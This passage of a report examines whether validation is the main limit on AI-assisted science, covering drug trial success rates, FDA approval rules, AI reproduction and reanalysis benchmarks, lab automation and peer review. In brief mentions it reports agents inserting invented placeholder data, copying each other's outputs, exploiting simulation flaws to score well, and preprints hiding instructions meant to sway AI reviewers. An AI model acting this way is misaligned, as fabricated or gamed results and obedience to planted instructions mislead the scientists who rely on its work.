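| Boston Consulting Group, in ProMarket | 80–90% | About 40% | About 50% in phase 1, about 40% in phase 2 |
| PitchBook, in BioSpace | 80–90% | 40% | 40–65% in phase 1, 29% in phase 2 |
| IQVIA, in Roland | 75% | On par with similar companies | Substantially lower in phase 1 |

The first two analyses report nearly identical figures for AI-derived drugs, so they may rest on largely the same trials. They reach different conclusions about whether a 40% success rate in phase 2 is ordinary or good because they compare it with different industry averages. PitchBook's figures come from just 10 completed trials. If four succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 74%.

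The advantage in phase 1 looks more solid, and it makes sense. According to Roland, most of the programmes IQVIA examined used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target scientists already knew. Better design can make a drug safer and help it reach the right tissue, but it can't change how much the target matters to the disease, which phase 2 begins to test.

Even so, an advantage in phase 1 alone would be useful. If 75% of drugs passed phase 1 and later success rates stayed at BIO's averages, about 113 of every 1,000 would be approved instead of 79. Roland sees no sign that the extra drugs that pass phase 1 fail more often in phase 2. Too few have finished phase 3 to analyse.

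### What drug regulators require

In most countries, a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has judged that its benefits outweigh its risks. American law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness since 1962, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally took this to mean two convincing trials. These are called pivotal trials because the FDA bases its decision mainly on them. Since 1997, the law has also allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence.

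In February 2026 the FDA made one pivotal trial, plus confirmatory evidence, its default requirement for approving a drug. The confirmatory evidence can come from laboratory work on the drug's mechanism, animal studies, related drugs or patients' records. Senior agency officials Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They argue that modern drug development offers many ways to judge whether a drug works, and that a second trial adds delay and costs $30 million to $150 million.

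The change is smaller than it sounds. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that it alters policy, not the law, and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 already had only one pivotal trial. The FDA may still ask for two if, for example, a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome.

Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial protects against chance. An ineffective drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. How much this protection matters depends on how likely the drug was to work before it was tested. If half of the drugs entering pivotal trials work and each trial has 90% power, about 97% of those that pass one trial will be effective. If only a tenth work, the share falls to 80%. A second trial would raise the share above 99% in both cases, but would also reject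 a tenth of the effective drugs that had passed the first.

Since 58% of drugs get through phase 3, the typical prior is probably closer to a half than a tenth, and the FDA's argument is fairly strong on that point. But a second trial also protects against peculiarities of the first. Biogen ran two trials of the same design to test aducanumab, a drug that removes amyloid protein from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The high dose significantly slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. If Biogen had run only the successful trial, the evidence would have looked much stronger than it was.

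*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The consumer publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills* calls on the agency to apply the same rigorous standards to every new product.

For some rare diseases, even one conventional trial is impossible. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy designed to correct his particular mutation, so there was no group of similar patients to randomise. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance for such individualised therapies. For these therapies, knowledge of the mechanism has to provide much of the evidence that would normally come from a trial.

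### Health services and guideline panels

Approval doesn't settle whether a drug is worth using. In an 18-month trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease, lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, reduced decline by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale compared with placebo. The difference was highly statistically significant, but many doctors doubt that patients or their families would notice it. BioWorld reports that a meta-analysis judged the benefits of such drugs not "clinically meaningful". Supporters reply that a small delay may grow over several years, but an 18-month trial cannot confirm this.

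In August 2024 the British regulator approved lecanemab. On the same day NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for, published draft guidance against it. NICE accepted that the drug had an effect but judged it too small to justify the cost, including regular infusions and brain scans to check for swelling and bleeding. The two bodies reached different decisions about the same evidence because the regulator does not consider price.

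Panels that write guidelines for doctors also have to judge the evidence, and many use a system called GRADE. It rates certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and observational evidence usually starts at low. A panel lowers the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results, imprecise estimates or patients unlike those the guideline is for. It can raise the rating of observational evidence for reasons such as a very large effect. The phase 2a result for rentosertib would start at high, but a panel would probably lower it at least once for imprecision.

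The panel decides separately how strongly to recommend the treatment, weighing its benefits against its harms and considering its cost and what patients value. The panel can therefore recommend against a treatment when certainty is high, if it is confident that the treatment does more harm than good.

The US Preventive Services Task Force grades its recommendations on its own letter scale. In 2022 it considered whether people without heart disease should start taking daily aspirin. It gave aspirin a C for people aged 40 to 59 with a raised risk of heart disease, meaning that the net benefit is small and the choice should depend on the patient. It gave aspirin a D for people aged 60 or over, meaning that it recommends against starting.

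## Which validation steps has AI made cheaper?

Before the Task Force could grade aspirin, other people had to run the trials, check the analyses, review the papers and search the literature for all of them. AI has made the steps that need only a computer much faster and cheaper, sometimes replacing months of effort with a few hours and tens of dollars. It has done less for experiments, which still need materials, equipment and time. It has also added work, because somebody has to check its output.

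### Searching the literature

Before testing a pattern, researchers need to know whether anybody has already published it. AI has made checking the literature much faster. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues used language models to repeat and update 12 systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on one medical question. This took two days, and the team estimated that people would have needed about 12 work-years. When screening papers, the system found 96.7% of the relevant ones, while pairs of human reviewers found 81.7%.

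A novelty check is harder than a systematic review, which starts from a precise question, because the same idea may appear under another name or in another field. Language models have a weaker record at novelty checks. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the origins of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

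People can also misread the result of a search. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The owner of a website listing the problems had not known about these solutions. The literature search was useful, but in October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself.

Many AI research systems may not check whether their results are new. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, most of which do computational research, and found that only 38% reported any method for checking this. The figure is approximate because the people classifying the systems agreed less about novelty checks than about which files each system had released. Searches also can't find unpublished work, such as Mestre's drafts on ART.

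### Rerunning published code

Running the original code on the original data can be hard because files go missing and old programs stop working on new computers. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026) describes a project that reproduced and tested 110 articles. Reproducing them took 347 researchers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026).

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether ChatGPT could help researchers check published work. In 2024, a group led by the Institute for Replication assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, compared with 91% for teams that used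 ChatGPT as an assistant and 37% for teams in which ChatGPT led the work with little supervision. Teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams.

The trial no longer reflects what AI can do, because current agents run the code themselves, read the error messages and try again. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested such agents on published studies. K-Dense, a company that sells AI research tools, says the test had 221 tasks from 54 papers, and that Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced 78% of them.

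*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) tested a larger sample of 384 papers from three leading political science journals. In its system, Claude decides what to do when a program fails, but fixed code does all the calculations and compares each coefficient with the published one. This division is sensible because an agent with access to the published answer might otherwise find a way to produce it. The necessary files were available for 251 papers, and the system reproduced every coefficient in the main tables of 237 of them (94%). Almost all the failures came from missing or restricted data.

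AI cannot rerun files that nobody has shared. Xu and Yang estimate that about 30% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted new transparency rules and about 80% were afterwards. For older papers and for fields without such rules, getting researchers to share their files would probably help more than better agents would. A successful rerun also repeats any mistakes in the code, such as accidentally dropping half of the patients, which is why the trial's result on major errors matters.

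Agents do less well when they have to write the code themselves. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), the strongest agents worked from social science papers without the original code and exactly matched just over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors.

Edison Scientific, which grew out of FutureHouse, set agents similar tasks in biology. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) describes 20 tasks, each based on a published study. The agent receives the raw data, 67 gigabytes on average, with a research objective and a general plan. It must then produce files such as a table of the genes that are more active in one group of cells than another. A program compares these with the files from the original study.

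In Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), an average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The best model in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the files. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 52% at about $59 per task. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, since Kimi K3 scored 47% for about $15.

Across all the models in Koch's test, the success rate was 30% for files that came directly from the raw data and 24% for those that needed three or more stages of analysis. Some runs, mostly low-scoring ones, contained invented placeholder data. The benchmark may slightly understate the agents' accuracy, because an agent that avoids an error in the published study scores lower.

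### Trying other reasonable analyses

Thorough reanalysis used to take a great deal of labor. In one project, 164 teams of finance researchers tested the same six hypotheses on the same market data to see how much their answers would differ. This took 343 people about 27 years of combined work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar project with 150 AI agents, using ten years of trading data for a large American investment fund. It took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

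The agents disagreed for much the same reasons as people do, though they tried a narrower range of methods. When they estimated how fast trading volume had grown, 95% of the variation between them came from whether they counted the shares traded or their value in dollars. Both measures are reasonable, but the dollar value grew much faster because the fund's price rose a great deal over the decade. Averaging the 150 answers would have hidden this difference.

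Gao and Xiao therefore built a system that lists the reasonable choices instead of waiting for agents to find them by chance. One agent lists the choices that were possible in a published paper, another rejects the invalid ones, a third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks the third's work. Each paper took two to five hours of agent time and cost between $28 and $96.

Tested on ten papers from a leading management journal, the system reproduced the original estimates in all of them. In eight of the papers, however, fewer than half of the valid analyses gave a statistically significant result in the published direction for the main conclusion, and in two of those eight, none did. The direction of the effect was usually more robust than its significance. Five papers included a claim of robustness that their own data did not support.

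In two of the ten papers, the decisive choice was how to treat people who belong to the same group. Suppose a company offers a discount in 50 of 100 cities, and a researcher studies 100 customers in each. Customers in the same city share wages, weather and local competitors, so they are not independent. If the correlation between customers in the same city is 0.05, the true standard error is about 2.4 times the one calculated by treating them as independent. A result that seemed to be three standard errors from zero (p = 0.003) is then 1.2 standard errors away (p = 0.22).

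Statisticians mostly agree about that case, but other choices are more disputable. In three papers, the agent that judged validity rejected the original researchers' preferred method. The researchers might have had good reasons for it, and someone who knows the subject would have to decide. The system already helps reviewers considerably by letting them find out, with little effort, which choices a conclusion depends on.

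### Repeating a finding in existing data

A replication does not always require new measurements. The second test of AutoDiscovery's finding about lobular tumours, for instance, used existing patient data. But somebody has to find a suitable dataset, get permission to use it and extract the right records. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) points out that most tests of AI agents skip these steps by supplying the data and code.

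Luebbert, writing for Anthropic in 2026, reports that her team asked several agents to retrieve gene sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database that researchers use to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests. The 120 queries covered 40 pathogens, and the team had counted the correct records by hand. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%, and newer models generally did better.

The agents were also inconsistent. One query was for Ebola sequences collected from people in Africa between 1 January and 20 June 2014, with limits on length and quality. The correct number was 266. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the same prompt three times and returned 106, 15 and 5.

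These errors changed the scientific conclusions. From the full set of sequences, the researchers estimated that the outbreak's viruses shared a common ancestor in January 2014. One of the incomplete sets gave 1922, which is obviously suspect. The set of 106 gave April 2014, which looks reasonable but is wrong. That set contained no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic began.

Much of the difficulty came from the database. Its website has filters that no single programming interface offers, so an agent has to combine several sources and may stop before collecting everything. Luebbert's team worked with the database's staff to write a tool, gget virus, that carries out these steps the same way every time. With the tool, every agent's accuracy rose above 90%, the best reached 99.7%, and most of the variation between runs disappeared. Newer models may eventually manage without it, but a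 fixed tool would still be cheaper to run and easier to check.

Validation also involves analysing the data and interpreting the results, and AI is much less reliable at interpretation. Edison Scientific's Kosmos, released in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. A run cost $200 at launch, and the company's scientific collaborators estimated that each run was equivalent to about six months of their own work. The final report cites either a paper or the underlying code for every statement.

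Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports.

| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Readers most want interpretation from such a report, but barely more than half of the 19 interpretive statements were right. With so few statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and four-fifths. Errors also accumulate when one statement depends on another. If each statement is 79.4% likely to be accurate and errors are independent, a chain of ten has only a 10% chance of being right throughout. Edison itself warned that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. OpenAI has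 since built a test of this kind of judgement. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) lists deciding whether a pattern reflects biology or noise among the skills the test requires.

### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can write a detailed experimental plan in minutes, but choosing the experiment that would do most to settle the question is harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on this choice with 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw the evidence the laboratory had at the time and had to say what to do next. The researchers scored its answer against criteria based on what the laboratory had actually decided.

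Of the five agents tested, GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 40.8% of the criteria, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Astra took about 5 minutes per task and Opus about 35. The agents were much better at identifying what a measurement was than at choosing or ranking options. On experiment design, the best agent met 9% of the criteria. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to do first.

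In one task, a compound that kills cells also switched on NF-κB, a protein involved in inflammation, more strongly than three other lethal compounds. NF-κB might have helped kill the cells, or its activity might have been a side effect. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out which, but ranked it second. The researchers then added one sentence telling Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a side effect. Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

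Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably use it. That seems right, but someone who already knew the answer wrote the hint, and a scientist facing a new problem would have to know which hint to give. The test is also small, with one run per task, and a laboratory's actual decision was not necessarily the best one. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, offers to make such tasks for AI developers, so it benefits if models do poorly on them.

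### Running experiments

Robots can already run some experiments much faster than people. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab, whose claims of new materials other chemists disputed, now runs experiments at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. The lab stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. If the robots cannot restart it, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from home.

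The most successful cases involve liquids that robots can mix in small amounts and measure quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories. GPT-5 proposed recipes for making protein without living cells, robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the protein cost 40% less than the previous best. However, recipes that work well in one system may not carry over to other proteins.

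Agents do worse when they can run only a few experiments. Researchers including Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, connected seven language models to two automated laboratories, in Sydney and Singapore. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models ran 4,079 experiments, averaging about 11 minutes each. In one set of tasks, a model had to mix several ingredients to match a target colour, usually within 12 attempts. In Sydney, 3 of 54 runs met the strict standard with four ingredients, and none of 54 did with eight.

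In some runs, the organisers also made the equipment start dispensing slightly wrong amounts partway through, without telling the models. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. In one run, Claude retested an old recipe and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency but dismissed it as noise and never recovered. An experienced technician would probably have stopped to check the equipment.

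Simulations are cheaper than experiments, but in this case they predicted performance in real laboratories poorly. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 out of 100 at optimising recipes in a simulated laboratory and 16.5 in real ones.

Automated laboratories still cannot do many experiments. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes the Stanford data scientist James Zou, who says that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder with animals. Zou says the laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Carnegie Mellon University planned to spend about $40 million on one that researchers can operate remotely. Simple demonstration kits that mix coloured light cost around $100 but cannot test a drug.

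Automating laboratory work does not remove the wait for cells to grow and animals to age. In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, each replication would still have taken an average of 90 weeks in the laboratory even if AI had eliminated all the planning, correspondence, analysis and writing.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test how well AI agents read experimental results. Its 100 tasks use the images and readings that biologists deal with every day, including those from failed experiments. DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

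That is a large improvement within a few months, but not enough for unsupervised work. In one task, Astra had to count the bacterial colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. In another, it correctly identified two patterns in a test of the colonies' DNA, but matched them to the wrong experiments and so picked the wrong colony. A laboratory that grew that colony would waste days before discovering the mistake.

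### Review by other scientists

Balazs Aczel and colleagues estimated that reviewers already spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. AI has since given them more to read by making papers quicker to write. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received more than 19,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 11,600 the year before. Growth in the field accounts for some of this increase. Google DeepMind says peer review will need new approaches to cope with the volume.

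Many reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. K-Dense cites an analysis by Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. Pangram estimated that 21% of the 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026, or about 16,000, were written entirely by AI, up from 16.9% a year earlier. Some may have been accurate, but if one of an editor's three reviewers submits a chatbot's judgement instead of their own, the editor has less independent advice than she thinks.

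AI reviews can also be easy to manipulate. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. Even reviews that read well may not improve the research. In Gao and Xiao's project, the 150 agents revised their work after receiving written AI reviews, but their estimates varied about as much as before.

AI seems more useful as an assistant to reviewers. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues used AI to give reviewers private comments on their draft reviews, for example where a criticism was too vague to act on. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The trial did not show whether the conference accepted better papers as a result.

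Across all these steps, the largest savings are in work that starts and ends on a computer.

| Step | Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Measured performance | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | About one work-year per systematic review | Two days for 12 reviews | Found 97% of relevant papers | Experts to judge novelty |
| Rerunning code | Hundreds of dollars per paper | No comparable figure | Reproduced 94% of papers with accessible files | Original data and code |
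| Redoing a biology analysis | No comparable figure | $43 and 7 hours | Best model reproduced 52% of files | A plan and raw data |
| Reanalysis | 27 work-years for one large project | $28–96 per paper | Reproduced the original estimates in 10 of 10 papers | Judgement about valid methods |
| Retrieving existing data | An expert's time | Not reported | 17–91% alone, over 90% with a fixed tool | Suitable data and permission |
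| Experiment design | An expert's time | 5–35 minutes | Best agent met 9% of design criteria | Experts to choose |
| Running experiments | About $53,000 per cancer replication | Much less for some chemistry | 0 of 54 runs on the hardest colour task | Materials, equipment and time |
| Peer review | Several hours per review | Minutes | No reliable measure | Independent scientists |

### The cost of checking AI

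Scientists spend some of the time that AI saves them on checking its output. In a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, 637 scientists answered questions about their use of AI. Hall quotes Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who led the work, as saying that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking. For 46%, checking takes more than a quarter. A scientist who saves ten hours a week and spends a quarter of them on checking still gains 7.5 hours, so on these figures most of these users save time overall.

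The survey has several weaknesses. The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users, and nearly half of the respondents said they used AI intensively. Google sells AI to researchers and has an interest in showing that it saves time. The estimates are also the scientists' own, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but self-reported savings still need an independent measure. The time scientists spent checking also doesn't indicate how many errors they caught.

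Some errors are hard to catch because agents copy one another. In Gao and Xiao's early trials, before the researchers isolated the agents, some agents found and copied others' outputs. Anyone who saw only the final estimates might have taken the agreement as a sign that the result was robust. Later in the project, the agents read the five top-rated reports and openly imitated them, which was largely why their estimates moved much closer together.

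Good records make such copying easier to catch. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly or a log of what the system did. From the code alone, a reviewer can see what a system can do, but not how many analyses it tried before reporting one.

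## Is validation the main limit on AI-assisted discovery?

AI has made analysis far cheaper than experiments, so many researchers now think validation is the main limit on discovery. This is true if improving validation would produce more established findings than a similar improvement to any other part of research. That is probably the case in most laboratory science, though choosing better candidates to test can help as much as testing more of them.

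### The argument for a bottleneck

Google DeepMind calls AI agents "conjecture machines", after the philosopher Karl Popper's description of science as conjectures and refutations. Agents make conjectures easy to produce in large numbers, but refuting them still takes laboratories, institutions and time. The company thinks the gap between producing conjectures and refuting them is widening in most disciplines.

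Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the cost of producing one more hypothesis is approaching zero, but the cost of testing it physically will stay high unless somebody invests heavily in laboratories. Without that investment, generating ideas faster will only shift the bottleneck to laboratory testing.

Some limits on validation are hard to remove with money. Clinical trials need volunteers, and AI could worsen the shortage by tailoring treatments to smaller groups. If each trial needs 1,000 patients and AI divides a disease into five types, each with its own drug, the five trials will need 5,000. Physicists with a new theory may have to wait years for a machine that can test it. Researchers can use existing records and simulations to discard weak hypotheses, but patient records mostly show correlations. Simulations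 leave things out, and AI agents are good at exploiting their flaws to score well without solving the problem.

Tomašev and colleagues also work at Google DeepMind, so these are not two independent opinions. Cory-Wright, who is at Imperial College London, makes much the same case in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*. The cost of testing can fall, however. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and cheaper DNA technology let geneticists replace small candidate-gene studies with large scans.

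The survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech provides some direct evidence. Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that validation is the main limit. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey. Only about a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The survey did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were, though Codreanu suspects that many deserve consideration. A backlog of poor ideas does little harm, because scientists can ignore it. Google DeepMind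 itself says that most scientists already had plenty of ideas and that the challenge is knowing which to pursue. If so, a longer list will help only if the ideas at the top are better.

### From 5,000 ideas to 21 advances

*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) records what happened to every idea in an automated research project on three machine-learning problems: finding which agent in a team caused a failure, making language models produce text faster, and detecting text written by AI. Over about a month, the system proposed some 5,000 ideas. A language model scored each one for its likely usefulness, its quality and how much the system might learn by trying it, and the system tested about 1,100 of the most promising. Only 21 beat the method they were meant to improve, or 0.4% of the ideas proposed and 1.9% of those tested.

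The scoring helped. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each problem, the success rate was effectively zero. If the scoring had been useless, about six of those 300 should have worked. The team concluded that validating and filtering ideas had become the bottleneck.

Programming errors caused some of that bottleneck. Experts examined 300 of the failed tests and found that these errors had stopped about 60% of them early. If the same was true of all the failures, only about 450 ideas got a proper test, and nearly one in 20 of those succeeded. With flawless code, the system might have found about 50 advances instead of 21. Coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so this problem has probably shrunk.

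The project could tolerate so many failures because each test cost little. It used about 20,000 hours on advanced chips, or roughly 18 hours per test. If each test had cost $53,000, as each cancer replication did, 1,100 tests would have cost $58 million. Weng and colleagues accept that such a low success rate makes their approach impractical for now in fields like drug synthesis.

When a computer can score each attempt, an AI system can build on its own results. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that beat the best existing method by 10.9% on a step in preparing text for language models, then used its own method as the starting point for further improvements. But when a system makes many attempts, a small improvement may be luck. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), for example, makes up to 50 attempts to improve a published method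 and stops when one scores higher than the original.

### Faster analysis or fewer tests

Suppose a two-year project consists of 2 months of analysis and 22 months of validation. If AI makes the analysis 20 times faster, it will take about three days, but the project will still take 22.1 months, which is only 1.09 times faster. Even instantaneous analysis would make almost no further difference. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that stays slow limits how much faster the whole job can get.

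Now suppose AI also chooses candidates well enough to halve the number of tests.

| Change | Analysis (months) | Validation (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 22 | 24 | 1 |
| Analysis 20 times faster | 0.1 | 22 | 22.1 | 1.09 |
| Half as many tests | 2 | 11 | 13 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.1 | 11 | 11.1 | 2.2 |

Better selection helps far more than faster analysis because it shortens validation, the long part of the project. This is the main reply to the bottleneck argument. Validation may well be the slowest step, but researchers can reduce the total time it takes without speeding up a single experiment.

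The example assumes that the tests run one after another. If a laboratory runs them all at once, halving their number saves money and frees equipment, but a two-year animal study still takes two years. Better selection also cannot remove the need for a final trial to show whether a drug works.

Economists have applied similar reasoning to whole economies. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that even unlimited automation of all cognitive work, about a third of the American economy, would raise output by only 50%, because the other two-thirds would limit the gain.

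For science itself, Agrawal and colleagues multiply four numbers, which are roughly how often a team finds a good question, how often it has an idea for answering it, what share of its tests succeed, and how many tests each scientist can run. If AI raises the share of tests that succeed from one in 100 to one in 50, the team needs an average of 50 tests per success instead of 100. Doubling that share therefore helps as much as doubling the number of tests each scientist can run. Agrawal and colleagues think AI has so far shown the most promise in choosing candidates to test.

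In their model, the team always has enough scientists to run every test, so the model cannot show how serious a shortage of testing capacity would be. Better predictions can also increase the demand for testing. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that after AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions.

*Aster* (Bicker, 2026) offers some evidence that better search can reduce the number of tests needed. The agent it describes, built by Bicker's company, improves computer programs by trial and error. It needs far fewer attempts than earlier systems, and the company describes this as working more than 20 times faster. That makes it practical to work on problems where each attempt takes hours to score. On one problem, predicting the activity of nerve cells, it matched the best human solution with less than a 190th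 of the computing. But the agent starts with a program that can score every attempt, and a biologist looking for a cancer drug has no such program.

### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

The early steps of drug research have already become much faster and cheaper. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold. The cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the cost of research and development per new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

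In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) built a mathematical model to explain how both trends could occur together. In the model, every candidate drug has a score on a cheap early test and a true value, such as how well it would do in patients. Predictive validity is the correlation between the two across all the candidates. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Companies advance only the candidates that score above a threshold. When good candidates are rare, raising predictive validity by 0.1 can matter as much as screening 10 or even 100 times as many candidates.

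A simplified example shows why. Suppose a company screens many candidates and takes only the top scorer forward. If scores and true values follow bell curves, the top scorer's true value will on average equal its score multiplied by the predictive validity. The top score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 candidates, 3.9 with 10,000, and 4.4 with 100,000. The table gives the average true value of the top scorer, in standard deviations above the mean.

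| Predictive validity | 1,000 screened | 10,000 screened | 100,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.07 |

Raising a test's predictive validity from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the result about as much as screening ten times as many candidates. With 1,000 candidates and a validity of 0.5, the result is 1.62. The better test raises it to 1.94, and the larger screen raises it to 1.93. Screening more candidates has a limited benefit because the highest score rises slowly as the group grows, and much of a high score on a poor test is unrelated to how the drug will perform in patients.

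Drug development uses several tests in a row, and their effects on the ratio of good to bad candidates multiply. Suppose there is one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, and each of three tests passes half of the good candidates but only 5% of the bad. Each test improves the ratio tenfold, so after all three there is one good candidate for every bad one. If one of the tests instead passes half of the bad candidates too, ten bad candidates remain for every good one.

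A test in cells could predict results in mice very well and still be no guide to the human disease. Companies may not notice this problem. They can easily check whether their first test predicts the result of the second, but rarely whether it predicts what happens in patients, because most drug candidates are never tested in patients.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that once a disease has a test that predicts what will happen in patients, companies tend to find good treatments and move on, leaving the diseases with poor tests. This would help explain why drugs have become more expensive while the technology has improved. The idea is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody has measured the predictive validity of most tests.

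On this model, having many more AI hypotheses is like having a larger collection of molecules, which helps only a little. AI would help much more by making early tests better at predicting what happens in patients. Drug programmes with genetic support have a better record, which shows how valuable such information can be. However, researchers can learn how well a test predicts patients' outcomes only by treating patients, so better selection depends on earlier validation, including failed trials.

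### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei gives an especially optimistic version of this reply in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that, once AI is powerful enough, biologists will make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. He accepts that cell growth and trials take time, but argues that intelligence makes it possible to get around such limits. He expects AI to design and direct experiments and invent new ways to measure things, as well as analyse data.

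One of his reasons is that much of biology's progress comes from a few powerful tools, such as CRISPR, which more or better researchers might have found years earlier. The history of CRISPR only partly supports this. Wrong guesses caused some of the delay in explaining CRISPR's repeats, but the best clue came from databases of known DNA, which were probably too small to provide it in the early 1990s.

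Amodei also argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. The lecanemab trial enrolled 1,795 people, and a drug with twice the effect could have shown a benefit of the same statistical strength in about 450. This is a good argument, but it depends on AI finding much better drugs, and the phase 2 results so far do not clearly show that it can.

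Agrawal and colleagues note that the heads of AI companies may be too optimistic, and that optimism helps them raise money. Amodei thought that sufficiently powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. His forecast period of 5 to 10 years starts only when that AI arrives, so it is too soon to say whether he is right.

### Are the ideas worth testing?

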